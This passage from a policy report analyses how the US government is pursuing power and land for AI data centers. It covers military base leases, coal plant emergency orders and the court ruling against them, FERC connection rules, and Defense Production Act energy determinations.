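| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1,800 megawatts | Part of a 3,550-acre site | Construction due to finish in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1,000 megawatts | Phased lease | Developer chosen for lease talks in July |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Not set | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | Proposals turned down for now |
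| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | About 100 megawatts of computing at first | 1,384 acres for 50 years | First operation planned by September 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | About $2 billion of investment | 1,201 acres for 50 years | First operation planned by September 2029 |

The size given for Fort Bliss comes from an Army official quoted by the Texas Tribune (2026). The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* said that neither deal was final at the time. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, a critical magazine feature from December 2026, reports that the Army has since leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle, but that most plans for other bases are still proposals.

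At these two bases, the Army expects to get computing in return for its land. *以土地换算力*, an article by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, describes a plan in which the developers pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centers. The Army wants each campus to combine commercial computing with work on sensitive military data. This links these projects more directly to defense than a campus that qualifies under Order 14318 by its size alone. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the deal's value, though, because computing has no simple market price over 50 years and the public does not know what share the Army will get.

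The Air Force started earlier but has made less progress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* dates the first call for tenants to October 15, 2025, and cites Order 14318 as one reason. The call covered five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. In April 2026 the Air Force also offered 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska for up to a dozen data centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

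In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, on different terms. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army would prefer a power plant with a data center and would consider a power plant alone, but it will reject proposals for only a data center. Bids are due by January 18, 2027. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, explains that the tenant must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

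This last condition ties a commercial project to a specific military need. Bases depend on the same grid as the towns around them, so a two-week blackout could stop work unrelated to AI. An inspector can check whether a tenant has enough fuel and generators to meet the condition, but nobody could check in the same way whether a commercial campus "protects national security", the phrase in Order 14318.

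### State and local rules on federal land

Tenants on federal land are still subject to state law. Congress has required federal facilities to obey state and local rules on air and water pollution much as a private owner would, so a gas turbine at Paducah or Fort Bliss still needs an air permit. Under the military leasing law, state and local governments can tax the tenant's interest in the property. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) warns developers that they may also face federal property, security and inspection requirements.

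Electricity usually stays under state control too. Two local cooperatives would supply the Paducah campus, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve their deal. The commission can ask how the deal would affect other customers' bills. Neither the energy emergency nor Order 14318 gives the Energy Department a vote on the deal.

Federal land helps a developer most with zoning. A county generally cannot zone land that the federal government owns and uses for its own purposes, but the law is less settled for private tenants. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed that federal law would block the state from deciding how to use the land, but held that the state could set environmental conditions. A county might therefore be unable to ban a data center on leased federal land, while the state could limit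 its noise or groundwater use.

Some bases are federal enclaves, where the state gave up its lawmaking power to the federal government long ago. State laws from before the transfer usually stay in force unless Congress replaces them, but later ones usually do not apply. A state moratorium passed in 2026 would have no effect on a data center in an enclave created in 1941. The boundaries can be complicated, and different parts of a single base may have different legal status.

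Local politics can affect a project even where zoning does not. In 2026 the two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. Pounds notes that the moratoriums do not apply inside the city, which has its own zoning rules. No local ban was therefore blocking the Oak Ridge proposals when the department turned them down.

In El Paso, residents near Fort Bliss have objected to the project's likely effects on water and energy bills. The city's member of Congress wrote to the Army secretary about the project's location, environmental effects and security risks (Escobar, 2026). Because the project is on federal land, residents depend largely on the federal environmental review, whereas on private land they might have had a zoning hearing and a vote by elected local officials. The Army has given the same organization, the Corps of Engineers, a role in that review and the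 job of negotiating the lease.

Water is another limit that the federal government does not fully control. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 data center projects in development along the Savannah River, including the federal one. Together they would need about 6,325 megawatts, and academic experts estimate they would consume at least 20 million gallons of water a day, mostly at the power plants that supply them. A review of the Savannah River Site alone could easily understate the combined demand, and *Seven County* makes it harder to challenge a review for leaving out the other projects.

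### Reactors for data centers

The White House order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, gave the Army until the end of September 2028 to start running a reactor at a base in the United States. It also told the Energy Department to allow privately funded reactors on its land to power AI and other national security needs, with the first due to operate by late November 2027.

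The same order directed the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities" if they were located at Energy Department sites or worked in coordination with them. The term comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act and applies to facilities that are critical to defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. The designation would not replace a permit, but if the president declared a grid security emergency, for example during a cyberattack, the Energy Department could order utilities to protect the equipment that serves the facility. Brookfield's Paducah campus is a candidate because of its location, whoever its customers are. The secretary would still have to find that it met the statute's test, which would be difficult if it mostly handled consumers' queries.

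Licensing is a bigger change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, normally licenses commercial reactors and lets the public request a hearing. The Energy and Defense departments can approve certain reactors of their own without the commission, and Trump's order relies on that authority. But a 1974 law requires a commission license for some Energy Department reactors that supply an electric utility or demonstrate a commercial design. A private reactor that sold all its power to a campus on federal land might avoid that requirement, but one that also sold to the grid probably would not. The requirement matters at Paducah and Savannah River, where the Energy Department has promised extra electricity for other customers.

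The Energy Department would own the land, promote the reactors and regulate their safety wherever the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no role. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar roles at Hanford, though modern environmental laws and public records rules would make it harder to hide a radioactive release today. The department has decades of experience with test reactors and may be able to judge a new design faster than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is a better argument for letting it oversee a small prototype at a remote laboratory than a plant meant to power a commercial data center for decades.

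The opening date of the first of these campuses is unlikely to depend on a reactor. Paducah's announced plan relies on gas and batteries, and Savannah River would start on gas, so both will probably need state air permits long before they need approval for a reactor.

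## Emergency orders for electricity, 2025 and 2026

New power plants take years to build, so the Energy Department has also tried to stop old ones from closing. In May 2025 it ordered the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep it open, eight days before the plant was due to shut. By the summer of 2026 it had issued similar orders for at least six other plants, often citing demand from AI data centers. It issued the orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that the first Campbell order exceeded the department's authority under that section.

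### What section 202(c) allows

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) quotes the two situations in which the government can use it. One is "any war in which the United States is engaged". The other is an "emergency", which can arise from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of power plants or other causes. In either situation, the energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver power or to temporarily connect their systems. He can do this without a request or a hearing. During a war, the text does not require him to find that an emergency exists, but the department has based its Campbell orders on the emergency clause.

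Until 2015, a plant owner could be penalized under environmental law for following an order. In 2005 the department ordered a coal plant near Washington, DC, to run although it was breaking air pollution limits, and the owner later paid a fine to Virginia. Congress changed this in the 2015 transportation law that also created the FAST-41 permitting program, so a company no longer breaks environmental law by following a section 202(c) order. The law also requires that an order that may conflict with an environmental rule cover only the hours needed to meet the emergency and expire within 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

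During the Second World War, federal officials used the section to connect neighboring utilities and move power to war industries. In December 2000, when California was close to blackouts and its largest utilities were running out of money, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered power companies to keep selling to the state's grid operator. The new Bush administration let that order end in February 2001. Later secretaries used the section mostly during hurricanes, heat waves and winter storms. The department counted 16 uses between August 2020 and the first Campbell order, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

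Most of these orders were short-term. The Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* includes one from June 24, 2025, that let Duke Energy's plants in the Carolinas run at full output during extreme weather. That order expired at 10 p.m. the next day.

### The Campbell plant

Campbell is on Lake Michigan and can produce 1,420 megawatts, enough for nearly five of the hypothetical 300-megawatt campuses. In 2021 its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced that it would close the plant 15 years early. A 2022 settlement with state officials and other parties set the terms, according to Earthjustice's *The Trump Administration Forces Power Plants to Continue Burning Fossil Fuels*. Consumers bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant as part of the replacement. Michigan's utility regulator and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in Michigan and 14 other states, approved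 the plan. They found that the new sources would more than replace the lost generation.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open on May 23, 2025. The law firm Sidley called the order unprecedented in part because the department had acted on its own initiative, not at a plant owner's request. Wright has renewed it six times, in August and November 2025 and in February, May, August and November 2026. The latest order runs to February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closing date.

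Wright later listed four grounds for the first order, and data centers were not among them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that assesses the grid, had warned that MISO was at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves when demand was high or output was low. Other plants in the region had closed, including 1,575 megawatts of coal and gas since the summer of 2024. Closing Campbell would add to those losses. Finally, MISO's annual auction for power supplies had shown a tighter balance for the summer, though MISO also reported that the results "demonstrated sufficient capacity".

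The Department of Energy first cited AI in its second order, *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), issued in August 2025. Wright called AI data centers a "new and unexpected source of load growth" and noted that more than twenty AI companies operated in Michigan. That number shows very little, because it comes from a business website's list of top AI companies, and a software company can work from an ordinary office. He also said that Consumers planned to supply 1,000 megawatts to a single large data center and was in talks about others, in a pipeline of 9,000 megawatts. This is better evidence, although developers often drop such plans.

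The same order cites a survey by MISO and its member states, which projected a possible surplus for the summer of 2026, then a shortage of 1,400 megawatts in 2027 that would grow to 8,200 by 2030. Demand from data centers was therefore a reason for Michigan to find more power within two years, but it was not a reason for the department to act in the summer of 2025. Wright argued that Campbell would be hard to restart once it had closed, and that new plants would open too late. MISO's fast track for new plants covers projects at least three years from opening, and a large gas turbine can take up to seven years to arrive.

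Wright signed the sixth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, in August 2026, with stronger evidence that demand was growing. MISO's peak demand had risen by 2,500 megawatts in a year, and NERC now put the region at high risk of shortages over the next five years, partly because of data centers. Wright also quoted a presidential finding from April that the country needed coal power for defense sites and for AI. But the order reports that NERC's latest winter assessment put MISO at normal risk for 2026.

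The sixth order limits how much Campbell can help a data center because it bars the plant from being a "capacity resource", meaning one that utilities can count toward the supplies they must line up in advance. Campbell can produce electricity on a hot afternoon, but Consumers cannot count the plant when showing that it has enough capacity for a new 1,000-megawatt customer.

### Whether the plant prevented blackouts

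In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Wright says that keeping coal plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". Environmental groups reply that nobody has shown the region ever needed Campbell to avoid an emergency.

The department's evidence is mostly that the Campbell plant ran. The plant produced about 664,000 megawatt-hours in June 2025, during a heat wave in which MISO declared a low-level energy emergency. From January to May 2026 it produced 1.43 million megawatt-hours, or about 28 percent of its maximum possible output. MISO declared a more serious emergency on January 24, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern.

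This evidence doesn't settle whether Campbell prevented a blackout, because a grid operator calls on plants according to price as well as need. The department would have to show that, without Campbell, everything else available in the tightest hours would have fallen short, including imports from neighboring regions and reductions by customers paid to cut their use. Campbell may well have made the system safer on January 24 even if no blackout would have occurred without it.

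### What it has cost

Published figures for Campbell's cost run from $43 million to more than $300 million, partly because some are gross and others are net. The gross cost is what Consumers spends on coal, workers and repairs, and the net cost subtracts what it earns by selling the plant's electricity.

Consumers says it has spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*), which appears to be a gross figure. Environmental groups put the cost at more than $600,000 a day (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). That comes to about $320 million over the 531 days from the planned closing to the seventh order, which is consistent with Consumers' figure. The Sierra Club's running total for fossil fuel plants in six states is also consistent, at more than $600 million,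 with Campbell accounting for over half.

The lowest figure, $43 million, is the net cost a lawyer for Consumers gave in May 2026, as Lavelle reports in *Trump admin defends its coal must-run orders in court*. At $600,000 a day, the gross cost by then would have been about $210 million. Sales would have had to cover roughly four fifths of that, which is possible for a plant that still sells a lot of power.

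*DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M* (Cook, 2026), published three months earlier, reports losses of more than $135 million, which is harder to reconcile with the other figure. A loss is normally a net figure too, so either high winter prices sharply reduced the total, or one of the two numbers covers only some of the orders.

Customers in Michigan and other states pay the net cost. In August 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let MISO spread it across 11 states, according to RTO Insider's *EL25-90*. Disputes over how to recover and divide the cost were still before FERC when the court ruled. Consumers Energy had expected its plan to close Campbell to save customers about $600 million through 2040.

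### The other plants

By May 2026 Wright had issued 13 orders to keep Campbell and five other plants from retiring, according to Lavelle. By early June the orders also covered the Stanton plant in Florida, according to a headline in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026).

| Plant | State | Fuel | First order to stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
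| Eddystone, two units | Pennsylvania | Oil and gas | May 2025 |
| Centralia | Washington | Coal | December 2025 |
| Schahfer | Indiana | Coal | December 2025 |
| F.B. Culley | Indiana | Coal | December 2025 |
| Craig | Colorado | Coal | December 2025 |
| Stanton | Florida | Coal | By early June 2026 |

The Eddystone case resembles Campbell. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, approved the plant's retirement in 2024 after finding that closing it would not violate reliability rules. A year later PJM reported that it might have to pay customers to use less electricity in extreme summer conditions, and the department relied partly on that report for its order. At Craig, a valve had failed shortly before the order, so the owners had to repair a unit they had been about to close.

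The department used section 202(c) differently at the Wagner plant in Maryland, where it let one unit run for more hours than its environmental limits allowed. A similar order could in principle help the hypothetical campus if its turbines reached their air permit limit during a regional shortage. The order would last only as long as the emergency required, and it could not replace the permit to build the turbines. The department has also used the section to restrain demand, in an October 2026 order about moving large loads to backup power.

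### Michigan v. Department of Energy

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order in July 2025. The judges heard the case on May 15, 2026, nearly nine months after that order expired. A lawsuit over an expired order is normally moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Both sides asked for a ruling anyway because every 90-day order would expire before a court could reach it, according to *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* on the Yale law blog Notice & Comment. Opponents also had to object to each renewal separately. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, filed more than 90 pages asking the department to reconsider the fifth order.

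Robert Stander, the government's lawyer, argued that Congress had given the energy secretary "sole discretion" to decide how much risk is too much. He said the secretary did not have to wait for a blackout, and that a retired coal plant could not come back in time to stop one. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would keep this power from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary", Utility Dive reports. Stander replied that the evidence had to match the scope of the order.

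Michigan's lawyers defined an emergency as something sudden, unexpected and imminent. Judge Robert Wilkins tested that definition by asking whether climate change is an emergency, since its worst harm also lies in the future but may require action now. The question was awkward for the government too, because if a slow, foreseeable danger counts as an emergency, a later energy secretary worried about the climate could use the same power to keep a nuclear plant open against its owner's wishes.

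On September 11, 2026, all three judges ruled against the department. Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from an electricity shortage and the department itself, not the states, must act immediately. She based this reading on the law's text, structure and history.

The judges read "emergency" to require an identified risk of a substantial shortfall and a need to act at once. Wright's first order did not meet that test because it described the "mere possibility" of a shortfall without specifying its severity, timing, location or likelihood, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

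The government reasonably replied that the word "sudden" applies only to an increase in demand, so a shortage of power plants can count even if it developed slowly. But the shortage must still amount to an emergency, and auction results showing sufficient capacity are weak evidence of that.

Section 202(a) helps utilities plan together through voluntary regional organizations such as MISO. Under Section 202(b), FERC can order a company to connect to others and supply them with power, but only if a state or a utility asks. Section 202(c), which follows both, lets the Department of Energy act without a request. Pillard concluded from this structure that Congress meant Section 202(c) to be roughly the last of the three options.

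This is probably the weakest part of the opinion, since section 202(c) does not mention the states or require the secretary to try the other two options first. In its petition for rehearing, the department argued that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to state decisions.

For almost a century the states have decided which power plants to build, expand and close, while the federal government has regulated wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Until 2025 the department used section 202(c) for short crises and left long-term planning to the states. Pillard wrote that the department's new reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and order them to run, whatever state regulators had decided. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes her warning that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions"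 that could destabilize the energy market.

The ruling gives some support to Kranz's argument that emergency clauses do not fit a shortage that grows over years. The judges did not question Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency and asked only what the statute allowed, the same approach courts took in the student debt and tariff cases. The government got less deference than the Navy did in *Winter*, where the claimed need was much more specific.

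The department can still use section 202(c) for a shortage caused by data centers. If MISO warned in July 2027 that a heat wave would leave Michigan 2,000 megawatts short the following week, and the state had no way to close the gap, an order to run an idle coal plant would meet the court's test. An order based on a forecast of rising demand over five years would not meet it.

### The seventh order and the request for rehearing

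The department petitioned for rehearing on October 26. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the petition, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. States may support this federal power even though it can overrule them, because shortages on a shared grid cross state borders and the energy secretary can order a neighboring state's coal plant to stay open when they cannot.

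On November 13, with the petition pending, Wright issued the seventh Campbell order. He cited a new federal winter assessment, which used Winter Storm Fern to show the need for plants that can run on demand. The Associated Press described the order as defying the court. That is fair with respect to the court's reasoning, because Wright relied on the reading of the law that the judges had rejected. Formally, though, the judges had canceled only the first order, which had expired in August 2025, and an appeals court's judgment normally takes effect only after the court has dealt with any request for rehearing.

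In December, the court rejected the department's bid to overturn the ruling, according to *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026). The government can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Unless it wins there, the other orders are also vulnerable, because the Federal Power Act lets challengers sue either in the company's home region or in Washington, DC. Opponents of the orders in Colorado or Indiana can therefore choose the court that has already ruled against the department.

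By the time the appeals court ruled, Campbell had stayed open for more than 15 months past its planned closing date. As with the Velvet-Wood mine, the government got most of what it wanted while the lawsuit was pending, but in this case customers in 11 states were paying to keep the plant open.

### Connecting large loads through FERC

Keeping a coal plant open does not connect a data center to the grid, so the department asked FERC, an independent commission, for a rule on connections that would not require an emergency. A 1977 law lets the energy secretary propose a rule to the commission and set a deadline for action, but the commissioners decide what to adopt.

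Wright sent his proposal on October 23, 2025, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. FERC would take charge of connecting new loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system, a job that utilities had done under state or local rules. His main ideas were:

- Utilities would study large loads and power plants together, under standard procedures with deposits and penalties for customers who drop out.
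- A customer that agreed to cut its use when the grid was short would get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days.
- Large loads would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they required.

The hypothetical campus would suit these terms because it has its own turbines and needs the grid only for backup. Its owner could promise to stop drawing grid power on the hottest afternoons, and a utility could then connect it without first building lines or plants to supply all 300 megawatts in those hours. The developer would give up a guaranteed supply for a few hours a year and might start operating years earlier. Such an arrangement addresses the main cause of delay more directly than keeping Campbell open.

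State regulators objected that the proposal would take over part of their job. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission but leaves retail service to the states. A data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, but its connection to a high-voltage line arguably falls under both federal and state authority. Wright argued that the connection is part of transmission, as it is for power plants, whose connections FERC already regulates. States feared that a developer could use a FERC-regulated connection to get around state decisions about who pays and who gets served first.

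In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, whose region includes northern Virginia, to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. PJM had to offer new kinds of transmission service, including some for customers willing to limit how much power they take from the grid. A developer with its own generation would no longer have to pay for service as if it had none.

FERC issued its orders to the regional grid operators in June 2026, about two months after Wright's deadline. Each order opens a case in which the operator defends its large-load rules or proposes new ones. Utilities, developers, consumer advocates and states respond, and the commissioners then decide whether the rules are fair and, if not, what should replace them.

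Rules written this way can differ by region, which is useful because PJM is already crowded with data centers while other areas have room. But a developer comparing sites in several regions would face different procedures in each. Much of the Southeast and parts of the West have no regional operator, so orders to the operators do not apply to the utilities there.

The *Michigan* ruling does not block this route, because the judges accepted that interstate transmission is a federal matter. But they also took seriously the powers that the Federal Power Act leaves to the states. If a FERC rule went beyond the physical connection and decided which retail customers a utility must serve, the states would have a strong case against it.

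## The Defense Production Act and the power grid in 2026

An order under section 202(c) can keep an old coal plant running but cannot fund a new transformer or power line. To fund those, the Trump administration has turned to section 303 of the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that also lets a president put defense orders ahead of others. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five memoranda under section 303 declaring large parts of the country's energy system essential to national defense.

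### How section 303 works

Section 303 lets the government spend money to build up industries that national defense depends on. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a president can buy or promise to buy a product, help companies develop production capacity, encourage mining and support new technology. Officials can also install government-owned equipment in a private factory. The owner must then give up certain claims against the government under the Superfund law on contaminated sites, and cover the government's costs if others bring such claims.

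Normally, the president has to take three steps before spending the money:

1. He finds in writing, with an explanation, that the product is essential to national defense, that US industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. He cannot delegate these findings.
2. He notifies one committee in each chamber of Congress about the shortage.
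3. If total support for one shortage would exceed $50 million, he gives the committees 30 days' notice, and Congress must pass a law allowing the larger amount.

Congress has passed such laws for a few small industries. It raised the limit for radiation-hardened electronics to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003, and set an $85 million limit for beryllium metal in 2009. Under the normal rules, the government could not pay the full cost of an $80 million transformer factory without a vote in Congress.

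Section 303(a)(7) lets a president waive all of these requirements during a national emergency that he or Congress has declared, or when he finds that action is necessary to avoid a shortage that would "severely impair national defense capability". The D.C. Circuit could test the first Campbell order against the facts because section 202(c) requires an actual emergency. The emergency waiver in section 303(a)(7) requires only a declaration, which leaves a court much less to test.

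Presidents of both parties have used the waiver. Trump invoked it in March 2020 for COVID-19, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Biden administration waived the spending limit in 2023 for several supply chains, including power and energy storage, according to *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, a March 2026 study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

A waiver does not give agencies more money to spend. Section 303 allows purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but it keeps the law that bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided. The exemption covers only the government's own purchases, purchase commitments and sales, so a company that builds a power plant with federal help must still follow environmental law and get its permits.

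### The April determinations

The five determinations cover grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum. All five waive section 303's usual requirements, according to the Sabin Center's *President Trump Invokes War Powers*. The determinations on grid equipment and large-scale infrastructure matter most for data centers, though neither mentions AI or data centers.

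In the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), Trump found that the country's capacity to make and install grid equipment was "dangerously limited". He blamed foreign competition, long production times and reliance on imports. His list of essential items includes transformers, power lines, substations, circuit breakers and the special steel used in transformer cores.

A manufacturer may not want to build a second transformer factory if demand could fade before the factory pays for itself. Under Section 303, the government can promise to buy the factory's output for up to ten years, which would remove much of the risk.

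The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale energy infrastructure, is a worse fit. Its list of "industrial resources, materials, and critical technology items" includes site acquisition and preparation, engineering, and permitting. Permitting is an odd inclusion, but the act's definition of industrial resources covers services, so the government could arguably pay for the surveys and engineering studies behind a permit application. It cannot buy the permit, because the agency that issues it must still apply its own statute. It can also buy sites only from willing sellers, since section 303 gives no power to take land.

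Trump blamed "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" for holding up these projects. Federal money can reduce financing risks, but it can shorten a regulatory delay only if money can fix the cause, such as an incomplete application or too few staff.

Neither determination quantifies the shortage, and the findings closely follow the wording of the statute. The lack of detail carries little legal risk because Trump waived the requirement to make findings. He relied on both grounds for the waiver, the energy emergency and a separate finding about a severe shortage, so the second would still support it if Congress ended the emergency.

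The Energy Department might lend the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus money for its gas turbines or help pay for a transformer. Determination 2026-09 does not define "energy-related infrastructure", so officials might also include a substation that serves only the campus, but the computer halls would be much harder to include. The owner would still need the usual permits. Foley's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* says the determinations do not directly require companies to do anything.

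Federal money could add a step by triggering an environmental review. Executive Order 14318 is meant to prevent this when federal aid covers less than half of a large data center's cost.

The Energy Department can also use the act's priority powers. In March 2026 Trump gave it Title I authority over contracts for energy needs, according to FAS's *Trump's DPA Play*. The department could therefore help pay for a transformer and move the order up the manufacturer's queue.

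### Where the money has gone

Congress provided at least $4.4 billion for section 303 and related powers between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and another $1 billion in the July 2025 budget law. The Energy Department says the $1 billion is for energy projects critical to national security. That sum would cover less than 1 percent of the cost of the Paducah campus and its power plants.

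Loans could be much larger, since S&P Global reports that the budget law also gave the Department of Energy $200 billion in loan authority through 2028. In *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*, Akin Gump expects the department to rely more on loans, guarantees and grants than on direct purchases, and perhaps to ask for an ownership stake in some projects. A section 303 waiver does not remove the loan programs' own rules.

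The department had announced at least four uses of the act's money by mid-October 2026:

| Announced | Project | Money under the act | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Twelve projects to support 13 coal plants | Up to $425 million | Steady power supply and coal mining |
| June | West Gateway terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million | Energy exports to Asia |
| September | Beluga-Healy power line in Alaska | Up to $150 million | A second route for power to cities and military bases |
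| October | Upgraded power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million | Growing demand from large loads and other customers |

Defense Production Act funding for the power grid in 2026 comes to as much as $700 million, and none of it goes directly to a data center. The Department of Energy announced $500 million of this in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*. Rodas (2026) reports about $700 million for coal alone in *Trump Funds Two New Coal Plants and Extends Another Dozen*, but that figure may include part of a separate $350 million program that the department announced the same day.

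The waiver probably made a practical difference. The coal package is ten times the usual $50 million limit, and the Alaska line is three times the limit. Without a waiver, each would have needed permission from Congress, unless the 2025 appropriation counted as permission.

The Alaska line has the most specific military purpose. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project to Receive Defense Production Act* (2026) describes about 223 miles of new line at a preliminary cost of $418 million. The line would give power another route between the state's largest cities and major bases. Wright said briefings from the military command in Alaska had helped confirm the need.

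The Virginia project is the most relevant to data centers. Utilities would replace existing wires with ones that carry more power, and use sensors to determine how much a line can safely carry in the current weather. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project to Receive Defense* (2026) estimates that this would add 290 megawatts, almost enough for the hypothetical campus, one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would. The project saves time by reusing existing routes, so an ordinary grant could save the same time. Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) reports that the department turned to the act's money as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out.

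The act pays for only a small part of federal work on the grid. In September the Department of Energy announced $1.9 billion for transmission projects that it expects to add 23 gigawatts of capacity (Howland, 2026, *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*). That is nearly 80 times the capacity of the Virginia project.

In October Trump signed another determination, this time to increase oil production. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes it as a formal finding that energy production shortfalls are a national defense risk. One of the April determinations had already covered petroleum. Oil generates less than 1 percent of US electricity, so the new determination matters to data centers mainly because oil projects could compete for whatever remains of the $1 billion.

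### Limits on foreign equipment

Trump declared a separate national emergency on August 26, 2026, over threats to the bulk-power system, meaning the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. The order lets the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities he considers security risks, according to Willrich's *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (2026). Utilities might also have to replace equipment they have already installed, according to Miller's *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* (2026).

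The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) relies on the same economic law that the Supreme Court ruled in February does not authorize tariffs. The order has a stronger legal basis than the tariffs did, because the law was written to allow blocking transactions with foreign parties.

The order could slow data center construction, depending on how the secretary uses it. Buyers already wait years for large transformers, and Trump complained in April about how many of them come from abroad. If the secretary bans major suppliers before new American factories open, the wait will get longer. Requiring utilities to replace banned transformers already in use could cause even longer delays, since they would compete with data centers for new ones. A ban on future purchases of a few risky control devices would probably cause little delay and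 might still remove much of the danger.

### The defense case in the PJM region

CSIS tested whether the power supply could limit weapons production in a war. It estimated how much of each material goes into weapons such as the F-35 fighter and the Tomahawk missile, then multiplied each amount by the energy needed to make a kilogram of that material. Titanium takes 361 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 155 for aluminum and 25 for steel. CSIS did this for three levels of production, the highest for a five-year war in the Indo-Pacific.

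At the highest level, making the materials would take 17.4 petajoules a year, or about 4.8 terawatt-hours. That is five times the baseline but less than two of the hypothetical 300-megawatt campuses would use. The estimate leaves out final assembly and many types of weapons, so the real figure would be higher. But even several times as much would be small compared with what US data centers already use. CSIS concludes that the country has enough energy for a war but may not be able to deliver it where factories need it.

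The clearest example is the region served by PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. It has 55 percent of US capacity to make titanium, 50 percent for aluminum, 31 percent for steel and 12 percent for semiconductors, so one severe power shortage could interrupt several defense supply chains at once. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, equal to about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025, but PJM's interim chief executive said in early 2026 that significant new generating capacity was unlikely before 2032.

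Something similar has happened in peacetime. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas chip plants owned by Samsung and two other companies had to shut down to save power for homes. In 2022 a large aluminum smelter in Kentucky stopped production after its power costs tripled.

As the smelter's closure suggests, data centers could hurt defense production by raising power prices, even if they never cause a blackout. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) cites an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor for an auction to secure power supplies for 2027 and 2028. The auction cost $16.4 billion, and would have cost about $6.5 billion less without existing and expected data centers. Nearly all of that difference came from demand that had not yet arrived. The estimate largely assumes that supply would have stayed the same, so it does not show that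 data centers alone raised the price. Still, metal plants in the region help pay for these supplies, even though some of the expected data centers may never open.

This evidence supports spending defense money on the grid in PJM's region, but it is weak support for giving data centers priority there. The metal plants have the clearer military purpose, and data centers are adding to the strain on their power supply. CSIS argues that the grid has to serve both, which is reasonable if new supply arrives in time. If it does not, the government could order data centers onto backup generators when power is scarcest during a war. That would be harder if the armed forces depended on AI running in those data centers.

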